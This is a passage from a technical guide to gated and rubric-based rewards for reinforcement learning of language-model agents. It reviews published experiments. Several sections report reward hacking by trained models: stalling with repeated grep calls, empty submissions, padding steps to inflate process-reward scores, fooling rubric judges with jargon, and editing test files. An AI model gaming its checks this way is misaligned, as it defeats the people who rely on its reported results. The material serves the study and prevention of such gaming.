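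These numbers also mean that the agent never gains by giving up more than 9% of its working repairs for brevity, or more than 5 percentage points of success to avoid the penalty. But if every serious attempt incurs the full penalty, the agent does better to give up on a bug it would fix less than about 5% of the time. To keep the agent trying on such bugs, the designer has to let it run a reasonable number of commands without penalty.

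## Setting how strict the gate is so that the agent can still learn

A gate can check the right requirement and still be too strict for the agent to learn from. With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every rollout scores zero, even if one of them nearly passed.

### How often a group contains a pass

Suppose a rollout earns 1 if it passes the gate and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent passes with probability $p$. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both passes and failures:

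$$s = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

When $p$ is small, this is roughly $Gp$. For groups of eight, it gives:

| Pass rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with both passes and failures | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.7% | 57.0% | 99.2% | 7.7% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the agent learns nothing from about twelve groups in thirteen. A group would need 69 rollouts to have an even chance of including at least one pass, and generating rollouts is already the slowest part of training.

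The difficulty is getting the first pass. A pass that does appear has a large effect. If it is the only one in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

Pass rates fall quickly as a designer adds requirements. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 80% of the time meets all ten only 10.7% of the time. If it must also fix a bug, and succeeds at that in one attempt out of ten, its pass rate is about 1%. Gating on only three of the requirements would let 51% of attempts through before counting the bug fix. Real failures often occur together, so the drop is smaller in practice, but it is still a good reason to gate only on requirements that justify the lower pass rate.

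Groups often have no spread in reward even when the only requirement is a correct answer. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the Advantage Collapse Rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards are all the same. It reports rates of 28% to 45% for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Across 245 runs, the rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the collapse rate and accuracy, so collapse may not have caused all of that variation.

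### A small coding model that learned to submit

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a model on coding tasks it could almost never solve. Their method, Gated Reward Accumulation, gives each reward a priority and a threshold. A lower-priority reward counts only if the higher-priority reward clears its threshold.

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. It had up to 15 turns to fix a bug, using a command shell, a file editor, web search and a submit tool that ended the attempt. Sun and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 3,000 attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then ran GRPO for up to 100 steps with these rewards:

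| Reward | Priority | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 | −2 for never submitting, −1 for submitting without changing the code, 0 for a patch that fails the tests, 10 for one that passes |
| Format, each turn | 2 | 0.1 if the action is readable |
| Tool call, each turn | 1 | 0.1 if the call runs without an error |
| Choice of tool, each turn | 1 | 0.2 for the shell, editor or submit tool, 0.1 for web search |

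Each valid shell command earns 0.4. Without a gate, the rewards simply add up, so an agent that runs 15 commands and never submits earns 6 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failing patch on turn 5 earns 2. An agent that can't fix the bug therefore does better by using up its turns than by submitting before turn 10.

The ungated model learned to run `grep`, a text-search command, repeatedly until it had no turns left. Its total reward rose throughout training while its outcome reward fell. With the gate, the same behavior earns −2.

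Sun and colleagues tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. "Submitted" below is the share of attempts in which the agent called the submit tool, and "changed code" is the share in which it edited the repository before submitting.

| Training step | Submitted, gated | Changed code, gated | Submitted, ungated | Changed code, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
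| 25 | 67.0% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 79.0% | 22.2% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Submissions rose from 47.6% to 93.8% at step 75, and changed code rose from 19.6% to 23.8% at step 25, so no single checkpoint achieved both headline results. The ungated figure of 1.4% comes from step 100, by which point the gated model had also declined. The gated model was still far ahead at every checkpoint, which is good evidence that the gate prevented the collapse.

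The model solved 0.2% of the bugs, or one in 500, before training and at every gated checkpoint, so the rise in submissions is not evidence that it got better at fixing them. Subtracting the columns shows that submissions with no code changes rose from 28.0% of attempts to 71.4% by step 75. Nearly all the extra submissions were empty. The likely reason is that an empty submission earns −1, while not submitting earns −2. The gate stopped the `grep` exploit, and the model then learned the next easiest way to raise its reward.

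The results were better on kBench-50, a set of 50 Linux kernel crashes, where the share of attempts with changed code rose from 12% to 42% by step 75, though the model still solved none.

### Where to put the threshold

Sun and colleagues also trained the model with four different thresholds on the outcome reward:

| Threshold | The per-turn rewards count if the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | does anything | Submissions and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps |
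| −1 | submits | Improved faster than with a threshold of 10 |
| 0 | changes the code and submits | The main version, described above |
| 10 | solves the bug | Improved, but slowly |

With a threshold of 10, the per-turn rewards almost never counted, because the model solved so few bugs. The model could still learn because the outcome reward differed between kinds of failure. For example, rewards varied within a group of one empty submission and seven attempts that ran out of turns. If the outcome reward had been 10 for a solution and 0 for everything else, every attempt in almost every group would have scored 0.

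It isn't entirely clear whether a failing patch shuts the gate in the main version, because Sun and colleagues' formula and description differ. In the formula, the lower-priority reward becomes zero if the higher-priority one is *less than or equal to* its threshold. A failing patch earns 0 and the threshold is 0, so the gate would shut. In the description, only a missing or empty patch shuts it. The per-turn rewards would count in about 0.2% of attempts on the test bugs under the formula, and in about 20% under the description.

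They probably followed the description, because if "or equal" applied, a threshold of 10 would shut the gate even on a solved bug. But the format gate needs "or equal", because an unreadable action earns 0 and its threshold is also 0. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by setting the threshold between two possible rewards, such as an outcome threshold of −0.5, so that both comparisons have the same result.

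### Scoring the steps only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) keeps the strict reward unchanged and adds a second source of feedback for groups in which every attempt fails. This feedback comes from a process reward model, a trained model that scores each step of a solution.

For each mathematics problem, the agent writes eight solutions and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some are wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all are right, the group has no effect. If all are wrong, the process reward model scores the steps, and each step $j$ of solution $i$ receives the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

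$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ and $S_i$ is the number of steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides the result by their standard deviation. Each step gets its own advantage, so training can make a promising start more likely even if the full solution failed.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

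| What the model trains on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Step scores combined into one reward, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Step scores combined into one reward, only when all eight fail | 26.7% |
| Separate advantage for each step, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Separate advantage for each step, only when all eight fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups mattered much more than how they were calculated. Applying either kind of step score to every problem did worse than using none.

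Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20%, which is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark and comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, and by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO's formula and uses no step scores, reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

The step scores are also a proxy that the agent can exploit. When the model trained on combined step scores for every problem, the scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so they were less fitted to one scorer. However, their higher score from the second reward model didn't come with more correct answers, as both trained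 models solved only about 1.6% to 1.7% of these problems.

Comparing the sums within a group cancels inflation that affects them all equally. It doesn't prevent padding, because a plausible extra step that scores 0.5 raises the sum for each earlier step by 0.5.

A designer who applies this idea to a gate on conduct needs feedback that measures how close each attempt came to complying. Suppose all eight attempts by the coding agent edited the test files. Scoring them by the number of test files edited would favour the attempt that edited the fewest, whereas scoring them by code quality would reinforce whichever violation had the best code.

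### Tightening the limit as the agent improves

If the requirement is a limit on some quantity, the designer can start with a generous limit and lower it. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, do this with the reward

$$R \times \mathbf{1}[C \le \alpha]$$

where $C$ is the cost of the attempt and $\alpha$ is the current limit. Their method, CurlTraC, keeps a record of recent attempts at each problem. It then finds the tightest limit, no lower than the final one, at which those attempts would have earned an average reward of at least 0.5. Suppose the record holds eight attempts, six of them correct, with lengths of 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 150 tokens. A limit of 100 would reward four of the eight, so $\alpha$ becomes 100. As the agent writes shorter answers, the limit falls. The calculation reuses attempts that the agent has already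 made, so it needs no extra rollouts.

Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce training in a simple case. An agent makes $H$ left-or-right choices, and only the path that goes left every time meets the final limit. An agent that chooses at random needs $2^H$ attempts on average to find that path once. With a suitable schedule, the number of attempts grows only as $H^3$. At 95% confidence, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts for 12 choices, compared with 4,096 at random, and about 12,400 for 20 choices, compared with more than a million. The benefit is therefore small if the agent already meets the requirement now and then, and becomes very large as meeting it by chance becomes rarer.

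They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve short arithmetic problems within a strict limit on length. These are the results on one of the three computers they used:

| Training | Correct | Correct and within the limit | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 138 tokens |
| No limit | 91% | 0% | 121 tokens |
| Final limit from the start | 61% | 61% | 5 tokens |
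| Limit tightened gradually | 74% | 74% | 3 tokens |

The strict limit delayed learning but didn't prevent it, and part of the 13-point difference might disappear with longer training. The limit itself also lowered accuracy, since the model trained without one answered 91% of questions correctly.

This approach works for length because a correct answer that is too long is still a reasonable attempt. It doesn't suit a rule against editing test files, because allowing three edited files at first would reward the agent for cheating, which it would then have to unlearn.

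### What the other remedies risk

| Remedy | How it produces passes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up | The agent imitates successful attempts first | It also copies the demonstrator's bad habits |
| Partial credit | Failures earn different amounts | The agent settles for an easy part of the task |
| Smooth gate | The reward rises gradually with success | The gate pays for poor work, and stays shut if every attempt fails completely |
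| Gradual tightening | The first limit is easy to meet | The agent learns violations that it must later unlearn |
| Easier tasks first | The agent can already do some of them | It soon passes all of them, or never faces the hard cases |

**Warm-up** is often necessary because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent sometimes shows. In one of Verma's first runs, the base model couldn't do the task, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Demonstrations can also help during reinforcement learning, but only on problems where the agent has little success. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) tested replacing one rollout in each group with a teacher's successful solution. Doing this in every group lowered average accuracy from 24.9% to 23.8%, because it discarded useful rollouts on problems the model could already solve. Limiting it to problems the model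 struggled with raised accuracy to 28.9%.

**Partial credit** can be given for violations without weakening a hard constraint, as long as every violation earns less than the worst compliant attempt. For the coding agent, whose honest failures earn at least −0.05, editing one test file might earn −0.2 and editing five might earn −0.6. If every attempt in a group edits the tests, the agent can still learn to edit fewer. But the mildest violation in that group gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely until some compliant attempts appear. The empty submissions in Sun and colleagues' results show how an agent can settle for an intermediate reward.

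Giving credit for something unrelated to success is riskier. Verma describes models that earn the full reward for format while their accuracy stays at zero. Verma recommends starting training with a graded gate and switching to a hard one once the model sometimes succeeds. Verma also recommends keeping the rewards for valid tool calls and the penalties for unsafe actions outside the gate throughout training.

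**Easier tasks** work because once an agent has some chance of passing and some chance of failing, a group of its attempts can contain both passes and failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets this out formally. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model with plain GRPO on only those MATH problems where all its attempts had failed, it scored 20.0% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after training on the full range of problems.

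When the gate is on conduct, easy tasks may also teach the agent little about avoiding violations on harder bugs. The agent gains little by cheating on a bug it can fix honestly, so it may rarely try. The designer therefore has to add hard tasks before training ends.

Some methods change GRPO instead of the reward or the tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which resamples when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, and GRESO, which saves computation by predicting which prompts will produce such groups and skipping them. With either method, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt breaks the rule.

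He and colleagues instead add invented rewards when calculating the group's average and standard deviation. If eight attempts all score 0 and the method adds one invented reward of 0.1, each real attempt gets an advantage of about −0.35. Training then makes all eight less likely, which pushes the agent to try something else. The method cut the collapse rate to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. However, it doesn't help the agent tell a near miss from a serious violation, because both get −0.35.

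### What each fault looks like in the training logs

A designer can check before training whether the gate is too strict. If the starting model makes 300 attempts and none passes, its pass rate is probably below 1%, and a group of eight attempts will rarely contain a pass.

He and colleagues warn that the loss and accuracy curves can look stable during training while the updates have no effect. The share of groups with no spread in reward is a more useful measure, and Verma advises separating the groups in which every attempt fails from those in which every attempt passes. The two cases call for opposite changes. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone apps, collapse was worst on tasks where the average reward was close to 1, so those tasks had become too easy.

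| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero and nearly every group fails entirely | The gate is too strict, the tasks are too hard, or the checker rejects good attempts |
| Total reward rises, outcome reward falls and attempts run to the turn limit | The gate is too loose |
| Submissions rise but changes to the code don't | The agent has settled for partial credit |
| Step scores rise but correct answers don't | The agent is exploiting the step scorer |
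| Reward drops sharply as the limit tightens and doesn't recover | The schedule is too fast |
| Reward holds steady but the limit stops above its final value | The agent can't yet meet the real requirement |
| Nearly every group passes entirely | The tasks are too easy |

The first pattern needs the most care because the reward is zero both when the agent can't do the task and when the checker rejects good work. Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, failed because a 256-token limit acted as an unintended gate, cutting off every attempt before it reached an answer. In a later version with a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were too long, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Reading a few failed attempts in full is the quickest way to find this kind of mistake.

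A high share of failed groups doesn't always mean a run is failing. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma drafted the order to stop the run. But the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from them.

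## Gating on written criteria judged by a model

Most of the gates so far used conditions that a program could check, such as whether the tests passed, whether a test file changed, or how many tokens a response used. Many requirements can't be checked this way. For example, a designer may want the coding agent to fix the cause of a bug, not just special-case the input in the bug report. To gate on that, the designer writes the requirement as a criterion, has a language model judge whether each attempt meets it, and withholds reward if it doesn't.

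A *rubric* is a list of such criteria. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and defines an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". But the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria, in which an essential criterion only has a larger weight, so a response that fails it can still make up the difference by meeting enough optional ones.

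A criterion's weight doesn't reliably show how much it contributes to the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for meeting and not meeting a criterion can vary from one criterion to another, so two criteria with equal weights can add unequal amounts to the reward.

### Essential and additional criteria at Huawei

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR³, a method from the Chinese company Huawei for training models that answer questions about images. In RLR³, labeling a criterion "essential" has some effect on the reward.

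Several large models draft a rubric for each question, and another model merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that appear in most of them. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. If a trusted answer exists, the drafting model must confirm that it meets every essential criterion. Without this check, a badly written criterion could make the gate reject correct work.

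Each criterion is then checked in one of two ways. For about 61% of the criteria, a language model acting as an *extractor* copies out the value that the response gives, such as a time or an option letter, and a program decides whether it matches the target. The extractor never receives the target, so it can't copy the right value from it. For the other criteria, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because a model that could see it might work out the answer and credit the response with it.

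The reward is a weighted sum of the scores $\tilde s_k$, multiplied by two masks that are each 0 or 1:

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. The content mask is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or below the full score of 1 on two or more.

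Suppose a user photographs a station timetable and asks about the last train to Leeds. The rubric and the three responses below are invented. Each sum is divided by the total weight of 10.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Short answer | Thorough, wrong time | Thorough, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the departure time, 22:47 | Essential | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says the train doesn't run on Sundays | Essential | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
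| Says passengers must change at York | Essential | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives the platform | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the arrival time | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the timetable's symbols | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **With the content mask** | | | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the short answer last, although it is the only one that gives the right time and is vague about just one essential point. The mask ranks it first. The mask also makes the reward change abruptly. If the vague response had fully stated either the Sunday exception or the change at York, its reward would have risen from 0 to 0.90.

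Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group of rollouts before applying the mask, so whether a response passes the gate depends on the other rollouts. They rescale because some programs give graded scores that bunch together. A transcription with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Suppose a response transcribes two essential labels with 98% accuracy. If every response in its group does exactly as well, they all get full marks. If another response gets both labels perfect, the first counts as only partly right on both, and its reward is 0.

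Conversely, if every response in a group draws a box in almost entirely the wrong place, the formula raises the best response's score to 0.5, which opens the gate if that response meets its other essential criteria. This gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, but it also rewards an answer that failed the criterion. Rescaling with a threshold of 0.5 leaves a judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so the problem is limited to graded scores such as text similarity and box overlap.

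### What Huawei's results show about the mask

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. They compared RLR³ with training on the final answer alone. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training questions | Final answer only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
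| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR³ scored higher on average each time, though not on every benchmark. With the DeepVision questions, it was better on nine and worse on six. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little high.

These results don't show whether the mask helped. Unlike the comparison runs, RLR³ uses a rubric, and it also differs from them in the extraction, the rescaling and the judge. No experiment removes only the mask. The gain could come entirely from the extra feedback on intermediate steps.

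The evidence on the checker is better. The model that extracts and judges scored 71.7% of criteria correctly before it was trained for the job and 95.0% afterward. The trained model scored every criterion correctly on 87.3% of responses, so about one response in eight had at least one scoring error. In a weighted sum, such an error shifts the reward by one criterion's share. With gating, an error on an essential criterion can wipe out the whole reward or restore it.

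Yu and colleagues then built 1,000 responses designed to expose false passes, 250 of each of four kinds. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were off topic, some were wrong but plausible, and some were adversarial. The adversarial ones used tricks that an earlier search had found to work on judges, such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon. The last four columns give the false-pass rate.

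| Checker | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With the image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With the target answers visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Judge only, no program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four checkers perform almost equally well on ordinary responses, and the one without a program does slightly better. Testing only on ordinary responses would therefore give a designer no reason to choose the safer one.

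In one case the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length and never named the boiler. The judge gave it full credit because the description matched a boiler. The extractor found no answer to copy, so the program gave the response 0.

Extraction helps by only 3 or 4 percentage points on the two hardest kinds of response. The criteria that went through the extractor still had a false-pass rate of 21.4% on adversarial responses. One adversarial trick is to work through several candidate answers and choose the wrong one, and an extractor may pick out the right candidate instead.

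The rates appear to count criteria rather than whole responses, so 18.0% is not the share of bad answers that would get through the gate. A response that fails two essential criteria gets through only if the judge wrongly passes it on both. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 3% of the time, but a trick that fools the judge once may well fool it twice. Even a low rate matters in training, because GRPO reinforces the responses that get through. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for a related error, which it calls vacuous credit, by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards credit.

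### Grouping criteria that are useless apart

A mask on a few essential criteria leaves the others in a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that such a sum can go badly wrong when the rubric is long. The study used GRPO and rubrics of about 30 criteria to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions. It measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The physicians' criteria were not used in training.

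Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response length grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

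The researchers could see the problem in the reward before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
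| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model that deletes its most important recommendation and mentions one more medical term comes out about 6 points ahead.

ProRubric, the study's remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five *bundles*, such as recognising an emergency or planning the examination. (The study calls them dimensions, but "bundle" avoids confusion with GRPO's groups of rollouts.) A bundle earns its weight only if the response meets all of its criteria:

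$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in bundle $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight. Meeting a criterion adds more reward on average when the model is more likely to meet the others in its bundle. Suppose a bundle has four criteria, and the model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then adds an eighth of the bundle's weight on average. If the model meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 73% of the weight.

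Each bundle also has a *failure clause*, a sentence describing something that voids the whole bundle, such as delaying urgent care. Nothing else in the bundle can then restore its credit, whereas an agent can offset a deduction in a weighted sum by writing more.

In practice, a model rewrites each bundle as a short paragraph that includes the failure clause, and the judge returns one yes or no for the whole paragraph. No program multiplies the $q_i$ together, so whether "all of these must hold" is enforced depends on how strictly the judge reads the paragraph.

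### Compensation between bundles

The bundles themselves still add up. One of the study's training prompts comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four bundles:

| Bundle | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Covers the likely causes, minor and serious | 118 | 51% |
| Describes the examination and scans | 36 | 15% |
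| Explains things clearly | 20 | 9% |

A response that never sends the patient to hospital can fail the first bundle, pass the other three and earn 75% of the reward. Listing causes also carries twice the weight of recognising an emergency, because the criteria assigned to the causes bundle had more total weight. ProRubric reduces the things a response can trade against each other from 32 to four. To make recognising the emergency a hard requirement, the designer would have to gate the whole reward on the first bundle. None of the study's experiments included such a gate.

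### Which part of ProRubric helped

The study ran an unusually good set of controls. Each result below averages three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
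| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each bundle | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria had no effect, which fits the earlier evidence that weights are a poor way to set priorities. Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length did not cause the loss in appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss.

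In the table, partial credit for each bundle did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score with no conjunction. The study therefore doesn't claim that a hard conjunction is better. The successful versions all avoid having the judge score criteria one by one for a program to add up.

The single-bundle version effectively gates the entire response on the entire checklist. It matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, probably because in about two thirds of its rollout groups every rollout received the same reward, so those groups had no effect on training.

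ProRubric also remains well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its answers still average 9,800 characters, and the study attributes the remaining gap to the sum across bundles, which still rewards added material. Supervised training on good example answers, with no reinforcement learning, worked better for medical answers, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 41.1 to 36.0, while ProRubric raised it.

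Changing how a rubric combines its criteria can't make up for a missing one. Adding a single criterion to the weighted sum, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly what grouping achieved. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1.

The results also vary by subject. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered little, and the rewritten bundles did much better. In writing, the plain weighted sum improved appropriateness. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). Bundles suit tasks that depend on getting a decision right better than tasks where each additional fact improves the answer.

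### Accepting or rejecting a whole group of rollouts

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward without the rubric. The method is for tasks that have a good reference answer but no program that can check a response against it, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper after peer review. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the words of the reference answer after its own reasoning. Words whose probability varies most between rollouts get more weight, since those are the ones the reasoning affects.

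Because GRPO only compares rollouts with each other, this reward can reinforce the best rollout in a group even when all of them are worthless. In the revision task, the model sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged and kept earning high rewards for it.

The remedy is to test the group before learning from it. For each question, the model that training starts from writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria, all of which the reference answer has to meet. It then judges 16 rollouts and applies two tests:

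- At least one rollout must meet each criterion, though it need not be the same rollout every time.
- The four rollouts with the highest rewards must each meet at least 60% of the criteria.

If either test fails, training skips the whole group and returns to the question later. Xu and colleagues deliberately cause the same empty update that an overly strict gate causes by accident, because learning nothing from a group is better than learning to prefer its most confident bad answer.

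They compared this with adding the rubric score to the reward. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training signal | Paper revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score only | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| Probability reward only | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Half rubric score, half probability reward | 54.6% | 52.1% |
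| Probability reward, rubric as a gate | 63.7% | 57.6% |

The sum did worse than either of its parts, and on paper revision the model again stopped revising. Training still updates on a group of unrevised paragraphs when it uses the sum, but skips the group when it uses the gate.

The gap between the last two rows overstates how much the gate contributes. The rubric score uses graded criteria written by GPT-5 and scored by GPT-4o, whereas the gate uses yes-or-no criteria that the starting model writes and judges itself, although Xu and colleagues describe the rubric judgments as identical. The full method also filters out questions on which the rollouts barely differ. In a cleaner comparison, which leaves out that filter, adding only the gate to the probability reward raises the score from 57.8% to 61.6% on paper revision and from 54.2% to 56.1% on medical questions. The gate made almost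 no difference on a contract-reading task.

The trained model also met more of the criteria on new questions. The share rose from 46.2% to 81.4% on paper revision and from 51.7% to 77.6% on medical questions. Some of the increase may be due to the probability reward, because that reward favours the same reference answers that the criteria come from.

This gate prevents the model from learning from groups of rollouts that are bad throughout, but within a group that passes, the reward determines which rollouts become more likely. The gate is therefore not a hard constraint on any single response. A rollout that meets six of ten criteria can score highest in its group and become more likely, even though the criteria are meant to be ones that any correct response must meet. The gate can also discard 15 good rollouts because of one poor rollout among the top four.

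### Choosing what to withhold

| What the designer withholds | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reward, if one named criterion fails | No answer is acceptable without it, and the judge is reliable on it | One judging error decides the entire reward |
| The whole reward, unless every criterion holds | The list is short, and the model already passes fairly often | Most groups have no spread in reward |
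| The credit for one bundle | The criteria are of little use apart, but an answer that meets only some bundles has value | Other bundles make up for a critical failure |
| The update from a group of rollouts | Another reward ranks good answers well but is meaningless among bad ones | Violations go unpunished, and good rollouts go to waste |
| Only the criterion's own credit | The designer would trade it for something else | The model collects the cheapest criteria |

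A veto by a single criterion is the simplest gate to add to an existing rubric. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for most criteria but cancels both that credit and the reward for a correct answer if the judge confirms a listed pitfall. *CARE* (2026) does the same with criteria added to block particular exploits. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, applies a weaker rule. An agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score only for that part of the rubric, so good scores on the other parts can offset it.

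The best evidence for requiring every criterion comes from Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to follow complex instructions with three versions of the reward. Rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, rewarding the fraction met gave 53.6, and a mixture of the two gave 55.7. The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favours the first reward. The model was also strong before this training. Its score improved by 6.7 points, so it must already have been passing about half the time, and at that pass rate nearly every group of responses contains both passes and failures.

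Judging errors limit how many criteria a designer can include in one gate. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a flawless response passes a gate with three criteria 86% of the time. With 30 criteria, it passes only 21% of the time, so most flawless responses would earn no reward.

For the coding agent, "repairs the cause of the bug" could be the only model-judged criterion that the agent must meet to receive any reward. The designer should still use a program to check the test files, since it can compare them before and after the attempt without reading the agent's justification for its work.

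## Limiting violations with constrained optimisation

The gates so far judge each rollout separately, but sometimes the designer cares more about how often a violation happens overall. For example, a coding agent may have good reason to skip the slow full test suite occasionally, but it shouldn't do so on half of its tasks. Constrained optimisation lets the designer set a limit on the violation rate directly, and training then searches for a penalty large enough to enforce it.

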